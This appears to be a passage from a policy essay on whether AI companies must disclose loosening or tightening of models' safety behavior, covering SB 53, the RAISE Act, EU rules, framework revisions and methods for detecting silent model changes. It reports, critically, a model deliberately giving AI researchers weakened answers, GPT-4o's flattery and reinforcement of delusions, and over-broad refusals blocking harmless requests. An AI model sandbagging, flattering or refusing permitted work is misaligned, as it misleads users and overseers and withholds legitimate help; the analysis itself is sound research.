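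### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two triggers as California's law, in almost the same words. It also lets large developers set their own test for what counts as a substantial modification.

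The main difference is that New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law and write rules. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to require notice when a company relaxes a classifier, without waiting for a new law. Large developers must also file a statement with the office and update it after a material change, but it covers their owners and contact details, not safeguards.

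New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act does not let individuals sue, so a customer harmed by an undisclosed change would have to rely on another law. Illinois may follow the two states. Its legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which six members from both parties introduced on July 23, would define the terms that California left open. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a feature.

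This definition does not mention loosening, but all three examples give people outside the company more ways to use the model. A tightening would seldom require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the bill, though neutrally worded, would require disclosure of loosenings more often than of tightenings. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which would take part of the decision away from companies.

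A "material modification" to a framework would include a significant change in how the company assesses, reduces or manages catastrophic risk. As in California, the company would have 30 days to publish its justification. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safeguards continuously and report to the government at least every six months. The assessors might notice a relaxed classifier even if the company had decided the change was too small to disclose.

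The bill is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. According to Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and said the full text would follow. These definitions may therefore change.

The bill would also override some state law if Congress passed it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July version overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, leaving states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The bill could replace California's and New York's disclosure triggers.

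Senators have been negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block a model goes well beyond disclosure and is closer to the FDA's power to reject a weaker drug warning.

### The EU's Code of Practice

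The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must go through the code's full risk process before major deployment decisions, including a "significant update" to an existing model.

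The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a Model Report, in which the company explains to the Commission's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools or a change in how people use the model could do so. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of completing it.

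If a company's explanation of why biological risk is acceptable relies on a classifier, relaxing the classifier weakens that explanation. Adding a refusal would rarely weaken it, so this trigger also applies to loosening more often than to tightening.

Signatories must also explain how and why they changed their frameworks, in a changelog with a date and version number, and send the new text to the AI Office within five business days. That is faster than California's 30 days, but the public may see less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also leave out details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

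### Grok's image tools and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. They must assess their risks every year and before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The pre-launch duty depends on the size of the impact, as under a materiality norm.

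In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to make the people appear undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the photographs showed children. In January, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. The inquiry also covered whether X had carried out a risk assessment and sent the Commission a report on it before launching functions with a critical impact. Opening an inquiry does not establish that X broke the law. But the Commission could ask whether the feature was dangerous enough to need an assessment first, without having to show that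 X had loosened an earlier rule against such images.

The same law could apply to a tightening, because platforms must assess risks to freedom of expression as well as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. If a platform's chatbot suddenly refused to discuss sexual violence, survivors could argue that the change had a critical impact on their ability to speak and find information. Jack Darcy could not have used this argument against Google, because developers bought access to Gemini through an API, not as part of a designated platform.

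An assessment under this law is no substitute for telling users. The platform sends the assessment to regulators when it is complete, but does not have to publish it until after its yearly independent audit, which may be many months after the feature launches.

### One relaxed classifier under each rule

The company in the invented example would have to tell different people about its update under each rule, and in some cases nobody.

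| Rule | When the relaxed classifier would trigger it | Who would be told | What and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | If the company's own test counts it as a substantial modification | The public | Restrictions on use and summaries of risk assessments, by release |
| SB 53, framework | If the company also makes a material change to its framework | The public | New text and justification, within 30 days |
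| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As under SB 53 | The public | As under SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed as introduced | If the change is significant and calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk | The public | Description of the change and its assessment, by release |
| EU Code of Practice | If it materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | The AI Office, and sometimes the public | Assessment finished before release, then a report within five business days |
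| Digital Services Act | If the model is part of a designated platform and the impact is critical | The Commission, and later the public | Assessment before launch |

Under SB 53, the company could argue that the model is unmodified because its weights are the same. A critic could reply that the law defines an AI model as a "system" that generates outputs from inputs, and that users now get different outputs. The company would probably have the advantage, since it wrote the test for whether a change is substantial. If it decides that the update is not substantial, and it has promised only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework, it can relax the classifier without telling anyone.

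If the company's framework specifically promised to block questions about growing viruses, the company would have to change the framework before relaxing the classifier, or break its own rules. SB 53 therefore gives the public more information about companies that make precise promises. It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

The EU code is harder to avoid. Even if the company says a classifier is separate from the model, its Model Report has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable with its safeguards in place. If the old classifier was an important part of that explanation, the company needs a new explanation. It could still conclude that the relaxed classifier makes no material difference, and the AI Office might not learn of the change until the next regular update.

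A company that has to report the change might still publish few details. SB 53 lets it withhold text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The FRONTIER Act would also let it withhold text to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term that seems to cover classifiers. But the company would have to send the government an unredacted copy, whereas SB 53 only requires it to keep one for five years.

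None of these rules requires the company to notify its customers directly. The developer of a health app that sends patients' questions to the model would have to look for the transparency report on the company's website, if there was one.

If the company instead tightened its classifier so that it blocked questions about common laboratory methods, SB 53's requirements would again depend on the company's own test. The EU code and the FRONTIER Act would probably require nothing, because the model would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe. A university whose biology course relied on the model could lose those answers without notice.

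### How Anthropic changed its framework

AI laws in California, New York and the EU all rely on frameworks that companies write themselves, so a company can change what the law requires of it by revising its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened their frameworks before California's law, SB 53, took effect.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a third-level security standard, ASL-3, which is meant to stop people from stealing the weights of dangerous models. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time.

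Anthropic treated the edit as a matter of scope, with the standard still meant to stop most outside attackers, as well as employees without that access. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The timing supports his objection, even if the practical loss of security was small. Anthropic had published the new text, but someone who read only the announcement of stronger protections would have had little reason to look for a recent loosening.

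Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026. Its policy had previously required it to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The new version dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also made a possible delay depend on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

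Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that governments had acted slowly and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In place of the old promise, it said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, and that outsiders would review some of the reports.

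Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed a draft. Painter welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but told TIME that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment causing alarm. Painter also saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' capabilities.

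Anthropic disclosed this loosening far better than the one in May 2025. It published the full policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, and discussed them with a journalist. But critics had no public draft to object to beforehand, unlike when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to relax its security rules.

SB 53 may not have required even that much. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate framework for complying with the California law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The 30-day rule applies to the framework a company adopts under SB 53. A company that keeps its most ambitious promises in another document may be able to weaken them without publicly justifying the change.

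### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025. A new clause said the company might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and check that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and to "publicly acknowledge that we are making an adjustment."

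OpenAI reasoned that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single safeguard, but critics of the clause worried that it would let the least careful company set the standard. If two developers had such clauses, each could cite the other's latest release as a reason to do less. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor only partly solves this problem, because OpenAI would judge for itself whose safeguards were stronger.

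OpenAI's promise of public acknowledgment is a rare example of an asymmetric norm that an AI company wrote for itself. It applied when OpenAI loosened its requirements but not when it tightened them. OpenAI did not say how soon it would make the acknowledgment or what evidence it would include.

The same revision contained a loosening that OpenAI left out of its summary of changes. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead who later criticized its plans for erotica, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models unless it planned to release their weights. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and he thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to be open about having dropped it.

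## What the cases show about direction

Twelve changes by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, listed by date, suggest that the timing of disclosure has depended little on direction.

| Change | Direction | Intended? | When disclosed | Who was harmed or complained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's self-harm rules, Feb 2025 | Disputed | Yes | Text the same day, but not in the announcement | The Raine family | A lawsuit, still open |
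| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Apr 2025 | Loosening | Partly | After the preview's release | None known | Old model available for another year |
| GPT-4o's flattery, Apr 2025 | Loosening | No | Vague note the same day, full explanation a week later | Users | Rollback began after three days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect, May 2025 | Tightening | Unknown | Redirect the same day, new refusals never | Trauma survivors, therapists, developers | Some notice of most later replacements |
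| o4-mini snapshot, mid-2025 | Possibly loosening | No | On withdrawal | None known | Withdrawn within a week |
| Gemini's access to Android apps, July 2025 | Loosening | Yes | Almost two weeks ahead | Confused users | Google explained the settings |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, Oct 2025 | Loosening | Yes | Weeks before the planned launch | Critics, advisers, staff | Shelved before launch |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, Mar 2026 | Mostly loosening | Partly | Same day, with lower safety scores only in the system card | None known | Paying users could keep the old model for three months |
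| Fable 5's limits on AI research, June 2026 | Tightening | Yes | Policy the same day, individual cases hidden | AI researchers | Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, July 2026 | Tightening | Yes | One day ahead | None known | Looser rules two months later |
| Fable 5's biology classifier, Aug 2026 | Loosening | Yes | Same day | None known | More loosening in other areas |
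| Claude Code's auto mode, Aug 2026 | Mostly loosening | Yes | One week ahead | None known | Anthropic extended it to other apps |

The longest notice came before a loosening that OpenAI never released. No rule on advance notice could have covered OpenAI's two unintended changes.

These cases became public because someone complained or a company published something, so they cannot show how often companies stay silent. Zhu (2026) counted more systematically in *Silent Revision*, but studied changes to frontier frameworks, not to models. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified every material change. The companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

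That is the best available evidence that companies are quieter about loosening, but it has limits. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted any commitment that moved in both directions as weakened, which raises the share of weakenings.

### Arguments for stronger disclosure of loosening

As in the tutoring example, people tend to complain about a new refusal but not a missing one. Most people never ask a chatbot how to grow a virus, so they won't discover that it now answers, and someone who asks with bad intentions has no reason to report it. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links reviews of the social chatbot Character AI to the version of the app available when each was posted. This is a good way to find out what users dislike, but reviewers are unlikely to complain about a missing warning they never knew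 existed.

Some tightenings are just as hard to see, though. AI researchers could not have told that Fable 5 was giving them deliberately weak answers, while GPT-4o's users spotted its flattery almost at once. The argument therefore supports disclosing changes that people cannot see for themselves, which include many loosenings and some tightenings.

Loosening can also harm people who never used the product. A customer who dislikes a new refusal may be able to switch to another model, but the victim of a biological attack has no such choice. This is a good reason to hold a company to a higher standard before it relaxes a limit on weapons, but a weaker reason to require public notice, since most bystanders could do little with the information. Tests before release, or a regulator who could object, would help them more. Tightening can hurt bystanders too. If a cybersecurity classifier blocks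 a programmer who is fixing a software flaw, everyone who relies on the software stays exposed for longer.

The third argument is that refusals annoy customers, so a company has a commercial reason to reduce them and to keep quiet about the risk. *RAW* (2026) uses records of real conversations to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user carries on. The paper calls this effect refusal aversion and finds that it shrank with each of three successive GPT-4 releases. Over the same releases, the refusal rate for the riskiest tenth of prompts rose from 11 to 42 percent and then fell to 26. The commercial penalty for refusing can therefore change, and OpenAI did not make its models refuse less with every release.

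As with Fable 5.1, a company will usually advertise a popular loosening but not how much it reduces safety. A company may also profit from a tightening. For example, Fable 5's hidden limits applied to work that could help Anthropic's competitors. A company that profits this way has just as little reason to publicize how many harmless requests the tightening blocks.

### Arguments against a rule based on direction

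OpenAI and the Raines' lawyers still disagree about whether the February 2025 revision loosened anything, and many updates move both ways at once. *RADE* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids the problem. A tester sends the same requests to the old and new versions and records each outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover to a person. The measure, which *RADE* calls behavioral drift, is the share of requests whose outcome changed:

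D = probability that old outcome ≠ new outcome

Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests. The new version answers 30 that the old one refused, and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The company could truthfully report that its refusal rate did not change, but D is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. D does not measure changes within an answer, though. Fable 5's weakened answers would have counted as answers, so D could have been zero.

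Supporters of an asymmetric norm could reply that it only needs a default for unclear cases. Like the drug-label rule, an AI rule could treat a disputed change as a loosening. The direction of a change is also often clear in a written policy. When Zhu had an AI system repeat the coding three times, agreement on whether commitments had become stronger or weaker, disappeared or stayed the same was 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Runs of the same system could share mistakes, but the coding was at least not arbitrary. For a mixed update, a company could list the loosenings and tightenings separately.

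A second objection is that tightening also harms people, sometimes in areas where companies say they are loosening. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all of them, as OpenAI had announced. But in early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, and a few weeks earlier GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel had risen substantially. OpenAI had announced neither change. A general statement about fewer refusals can therefore be true and still mislead someone who depends on one topic. Repeating an encyclopedia is an unusual task, though, so the results don't show that people with ordinary questions got refusals.

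The best answer to this objection is that an asymmetric norm could require basic notice of every change and fuller disclosure of loosenings, because a company can restore an answer but cannot take back instructions for a weapon. Still, restoring an answer later does not help a survivor whose app failed partway through an interview.

Notice could also help people who want to misuse a model. If a company announces that it has relaxed a limit, they know which limit to test. But they can find that out by trying, and the company need not publish the exact boundary. Advance notice of a tightening can be more dangerous than advance notice of a loosening, because they learn how long they have left to use the old version, whereas they can't exploit a loosening until it takes effect. In areas such as weapons and hacking, the risk of misuse is therefore a reason to give shorter notice of tightening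 than of loosening.

The last objection is that extra duties would discourage companies from correcting excessive refusals. If Anthropic had needed to write a long report and observe a waiting period for each correction to Fable 5's overly broad biology safeguards, it might have made fewer corrections or made them later. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist even thresholds that treat loosening and tightening alike, because of compliance costs and lost flexibility.

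Corrections can carry a risk, though, and the company may not know how large it is without testing. *EmoRSS* (2026) describes a method for stopping models from refusing harmless requests just because they are emotional. Out of 128 such requests, the method raised the number of useful answers from 98 to 112 in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and from 110 to 119 in another, Qwen3-8B. Compliance with harmful requests did not change in Llama but rose from 0.52 to 2.08 percent in Qwen, which is still low. Before calling a loosening a correction, a company should therefore measure both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones, which needn't take long if it already has the tests.

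### Disclosing every change, or only the ones that matter

Under a symmetric norm, nobody has to decide first whether a change loosens or tightens a model's safety behavior. Fable 5's hidden limits and its looser biology classifier would both require disclosure. The drawback is that developers would get so many notices that they would learn to ignore them, just as they would ignore a version number that rose with every changed refusal. A company could reduce the problem by recording every change in a public log and sending alerts only about the important ones, but it would then need a way to decide which changes those are.

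The materiality norm starts from a test in *Update Opacity* (2026), which argues that developers should disclose changes above a threshold if they affect how people ought to interpret or rely on a system's output. Its main example is a stroke triage system. Doctors learn from experience when to trust the system's output, and an update can make that experience misleading. Notice of the update should appear where doctors use the system, and its detail should depend on their role and how urgent their work is.

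The threshold is hard to set. If the company sets it, the company decides whether it has to disclose anything, as under California's SB 53. If a regulator sets it using a fixed set of test questions, the company can keep the model's behavior steady on those questions while it changes on others. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this risk and suggest rotating the questions or giving private ones to qualified outsiders. Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group, as Google's did with the users of Darcy's apps.

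Even with these problems, materiality fits the cases best. It covers both severe harm to outsiders, which is the best reason for the asymmetric norm, and a survivor's lost access to an app. Direction is still useful when a company cannot tell how much a change matters. A company that relaxes a limit on biological weapons without knowing the effect should assume that the change is material.

### Whether outsiders can detect silent changes

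Disclosure would matter less if outsiders could reliably find changes on their own. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to do so, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions that a model should not answer directly. The researchers read every reply. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. The company's two models moved in opposite directions over the same three months, although the change in GPT-3.5 is a difference of six questions and could partly be chance.

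Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were comparing. Someone looking for silent changes must first work out whether the model has changed at all, and a model's answers vary between runs even when it hasn't. On an opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8 percent of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0 percent.

Later researchers developed statistical tests for this. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two large samples of answers, which is expensive to repeat every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities that a language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. For more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189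 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models, and recorded these logarithms.

The numbers fluctuate, so the researchers compared the averages of neighboring groups of 24 readings. They reported a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but none at the 19 run by OpenAI. In a separate trial on 290 altered copies of five small models, the test would rate an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned the necessary numbers.

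Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by using only the tokens themselves. At the least random setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. The researchers searched for prompts where two first tokens were almost tied, so the model sometimes gave one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then only one of the two tokens appears.

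A short test of this kind can raise false alarms. If two tokens are exactly tied and the tester asks three times, an unchanged model gives the same token every time with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. Ten requests reduce this to 0.2 percent. The researchers instead combined five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted only shifts in which the old and new patterns each lasted at least four days. Their method scored 0.90 on altered copies of nine small models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. They then watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog directly confirmed one, but nobody outside the providers knows how many of the other seven were false alarms.

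Other tests have different limits. In all six of its trials, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected hidden prompts meant to remove a model's restrictions. But neither that test nor the two methods it was compared with could reliably detect slightly compressed versions of two models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers providers that try to evade detection, for instance by substituting another model for only a random share of requests.

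A signal that a model has changed does not show whether its limits became looser or tighter. When Chauvin and Le Merrer's group asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Tests that detect changes in a model may also miss changes outside it. For example, if a company relaxes a classifier that reacts only to virology questions, the response to the test prompt "x" stays the same.

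To tell whether a model's safety behavior has loosened or tightened, a tester has to ask enough questions about the restricted subject to separate a real change from noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) measured how many that takes. When Kaplan compared each of 40 model configurations with itself, the test of harmful requests never showed a false change. But the test had only 35 questions, so a change had to reach 11 to 23 percentage points to be detected four times out of five. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 5-point change as reliably would take roughly 170 to 760. A test of Kaplan's size would probably have missed the 6-point drop in GPT-5.3 Instant's score on sexual content. Kaplan's test also left out chemical and biological weapons, where an undetected loosening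 could do the most damage.

A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with its step-by-step reasoning on, and to 42 percent with it off. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the result does not show how often company updates have such effects.

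Longer conversations make testing even harder. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had an AI model play a troubled user in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, starting from 14 prompts. They compared their October 2025 results for one GPT-5 alias with an earlier group's results from August. In August, behavior such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as frequent as protective behavior such as disagreeing or suggesting help. By October, protective behavior was far more frequent. At about that time, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress, which may explain the reversal, but 14 prompts is a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app, so tests of one may not apply to the other.

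Testers also face legal limits. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers they examined have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be used against it. Outsiders can often detect that a model has changed, and sometimes how, but because of these limits their testing cannot replace disclosure by the company.

### How long to wait before a change

A company that has decided on a change must choose how much notice to give. Each extra day of notice gives developers more time to test their products and critics more time to find flaws, but it also delays the change. An invented example shows how to weigh these benefits against the delay.

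Suppose the first day of notice prevents $100,000 of expected harm, and each later day prevents 10 percent less than the day before because people do the most useful checks first. Day n then prevents $100,000 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ of expected harm. The company should keep adding days as long as the next one prevents more harm than the delay costs. The table applies this rule to four changes, one of which starts at a lower value because there is less to check.

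| Invented figures, in thousands of dollars | Value of first day's notice | Cost of each day's delay | Best notice period | Net result of a fixed 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening: the model starts answering advanced virology questions | 100 | 20 | 16 days | +358 |
| Tightening: the model stops answering them | 100 | 150 | None | −3,542 |
| Loosening: the model stops refusing harmless health questions | 20 | 50 | None | −1,308 |
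| Tightening: the model starts refusing accounts of sexual violence | 100 | 10 | 22 days | +658 |

For the virology loosening, the sixteenth day of notice prevents about $20,600 of harm, slightly more than the $20,000 that each day of delay costs. The seventeenth day prevents only about $18,500, so the company should give 16 days' notice.

The two virology changes show when a longer wait for loosening makes sense. Waiting to loosen the limit keeps the old safeguard in place and mainly slows research, whereas waiting to tighten it leaves dangerous answers available. The opposite is true of the other two changes, because delaying the health update keeps useful answers from people who need them, while delaying the new refusals gives therapists time to find another tool. A 30-day wait for every loosening would suit the virology change but do far more harm than good for the health update.

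The result also depends on the estimates. If slower virology research cost $60,000 a day instead of $20,000, the best notice period would fall from 16 days to 5. Notice is much less useful if the company goes ahead with a change regardless of what it learns, as OpenAI at first did with adult mode.

The calculation applies only to timing, because it covers only the harm caused by delay. Publishing more detail takes staff time for testing and may help attackers, but these drawbacks do not grow with each day of waiting. A company may therefore have good reason to act immediately and still owe people a full account. The drug-label rule already treats speed and detail separately. Likewise, one day's notice was reasonable for Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier, but Anthropic could still have estimated, then or soon afterwards, how many more harmless requests the classifier would block.

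## What downstream users need to be told, and when

Developers, hospitals, company administrators, parents and researchers may all depend on the same model, but each will have a different decision to make when the model's safety behavior changes. The lead times below are rough estimates, and large organizations will often need longer.

### What each kind of user has to decide

Developers who run their own filters need to know whether those filters still cover what the model does. For example, a tutoring app may block sexual content with its own software but rely on the model to refuse questions about explosives. If the AI company relaxes that refusal, the app's developer has to add a filter or choose another model. If the company adds refusals, the developer has to check which lessons they interrupt. That check may take a few hours with an existing set of tests, but building and testing a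 new filter could take two weeks or more.

OpenAI gave developers some help with this in June 2026. Its API can now return moderation scores for both the request and the answer, and a new dashboard shows which requests OpenAI blocked. A sudden rise in blocked requests would alert a developer to a tightening. After a loosening the number would fall, but the dashboard would not show how the model answered the requests that were no longer blocked. That same month, OpenAI announced that on November 30 it would close its Evals platform, which developers could use to test models, and recommended that they move to another tool.

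Organizations that serve children or patients have to decide whether people may keep using the tool, and with how much supervision. Suppose a clinic's chatbot starts answering questions about drug doses that it used to refuse and pass to a nurse. Someone with clinical responsibility has to read sample answers, decide which questions should still go to the nurse, and brief the staff. This could easily take a month, or longer if a committee has to approve the decision. A new refusal takes preparation too. If a model stops talking with students about self-harm, their school needs a counselor ready for the students it turns away.

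OpenAI has sometimes given organizations more time with a retiring model than individuals. According to its help page, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but let business and education customers use it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until April 3.

Company administrators decide which models and tools employees may use. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (June 2025) warned customers that its coding assistant, Copilot, would soon lose several OpenAI models. Administrators at large companies might have to enable the replacements in their policy settings before employees could use them, and had 47 days to do so before GPT-4o was removed. Changing the setting takes minutes, but a security review of the new model can take weeks. Many administrators control access with a list of approved model names, which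 does not protect them if a model's behavior changes but its name stays the same.

End users mostly have to decide whether to trust an answer or look elsewhere. They decide in moments, so they need the notice inside the conversation. If they are about to lose something they rely on, they also need notice in advance. OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back in 2025 partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model. Parents may need a week or two to adjust a child's settings and talk about the change.

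Outside evaluators have to decide whether their earlier results still hold and which tests to repeat. They can collect answers from the old version only while it is still running, so a few weeks with both the old and new versions available would help them more than an early announcement alone. Automated tests may take a day, but people may need weeks to grade the answers.

Evaluators may also find it harder to detect silent changes in newer models. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or let users set the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The two low-cost monitoring methods from Chauvin and colleagues each rely on one of these features, so neither would work as published on GPT-6 Astra. Its evaluators therefore depend more on what OpenAI tells them.

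### What a useful notice contains

Nine fields would cover most of these decisions. A company should normally provide all nine in advance, but it can provide some later when it has to tighten a limit urgently.

| Field | Ordinary change | Urgent tightening | Matters more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed, and at which layer | In advance | Same day | Both |
| Direction, topic by topic | In advance | Same day | Both |
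| Models, aliases and products affected | In advance | Same day | Both |
| Date the change takes effect | In advance | Same day | Both |
| Reason | In advance | Can follow | Loosening |
| Harmless requests blocked, before and after | In advance | Can follow | Tightening |
| Harmful requests let through, before and after | In advance | Can follow | Loosening |
| How to keep or restore the old behavior, and until when | In advance | Same day | Both |
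| What the company is withholding for security | In advance | Same day | Both |

Developers know what to test when a notice names the layer that changed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40 percent faster in the API and that its weights had not changed. A similar statement about a classifier update would let developers focus their tests on the topics the classifier covers.

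Exact dates are useful even when users learn them after a change. In a release note dated February 4, 2026, OpenAI listed recent changes to how long GPT-5.2 reasons before answering, including an accidental reduction on January 10. A user whose answers had become worse that month could use the note to find a likely cause, but only 25 days after the reduction.

The reason for a change matters more when a company loosens a model's safety behavior, because users need to know whether the company corrected a mistake or decided to allow something it used to prohibit. When a company urgently tightens that behavior, explaining the reason too early could reveal a weakness that attackers can still exploit.

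The company should test both versions on the same set of requests and report how many there were. Schools and hospitals also need results from long conversations, because GPT-4o handled self-harm much worse over several turns than in a single answer.

If customers can keep the old behavior, they need to know for how long. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI let developers keep the older gpt-realtime-mini snapshot, then shut it down on July 23 after three months' notice. A company can usually let customers keep a stricter limit without endangering anyone else. Letting everyone opt out of a tightening could defeat its purpose, so the company might instead offer exemptions to verified customers. Jack Darcy could have applied for one to keep the trauma apps working.

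A company that withholds a classifier's exact boundary, or the attack that led to an urgent fix, should still tell readers what kind of information it left out, so that a regulator or trusted evaluator can ask to see it.

After an urgent tightening, the company should also give a date for publishing the remaining fields. Developers could then plan for the missing figures, such as the false-positive estimate that Anthropic left out when it tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity limits.

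### How current practice compares

Companies do better at keeping changelogs than at recording changes in safety behavior. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities that scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. It assessed 13 companies, using each one's flagship model from spring 2025. All 13 had a public changelog, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not published a versioning protocol, which explains how a company labels, updates and retires its models.

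The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41. A harder test may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74 percent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results.

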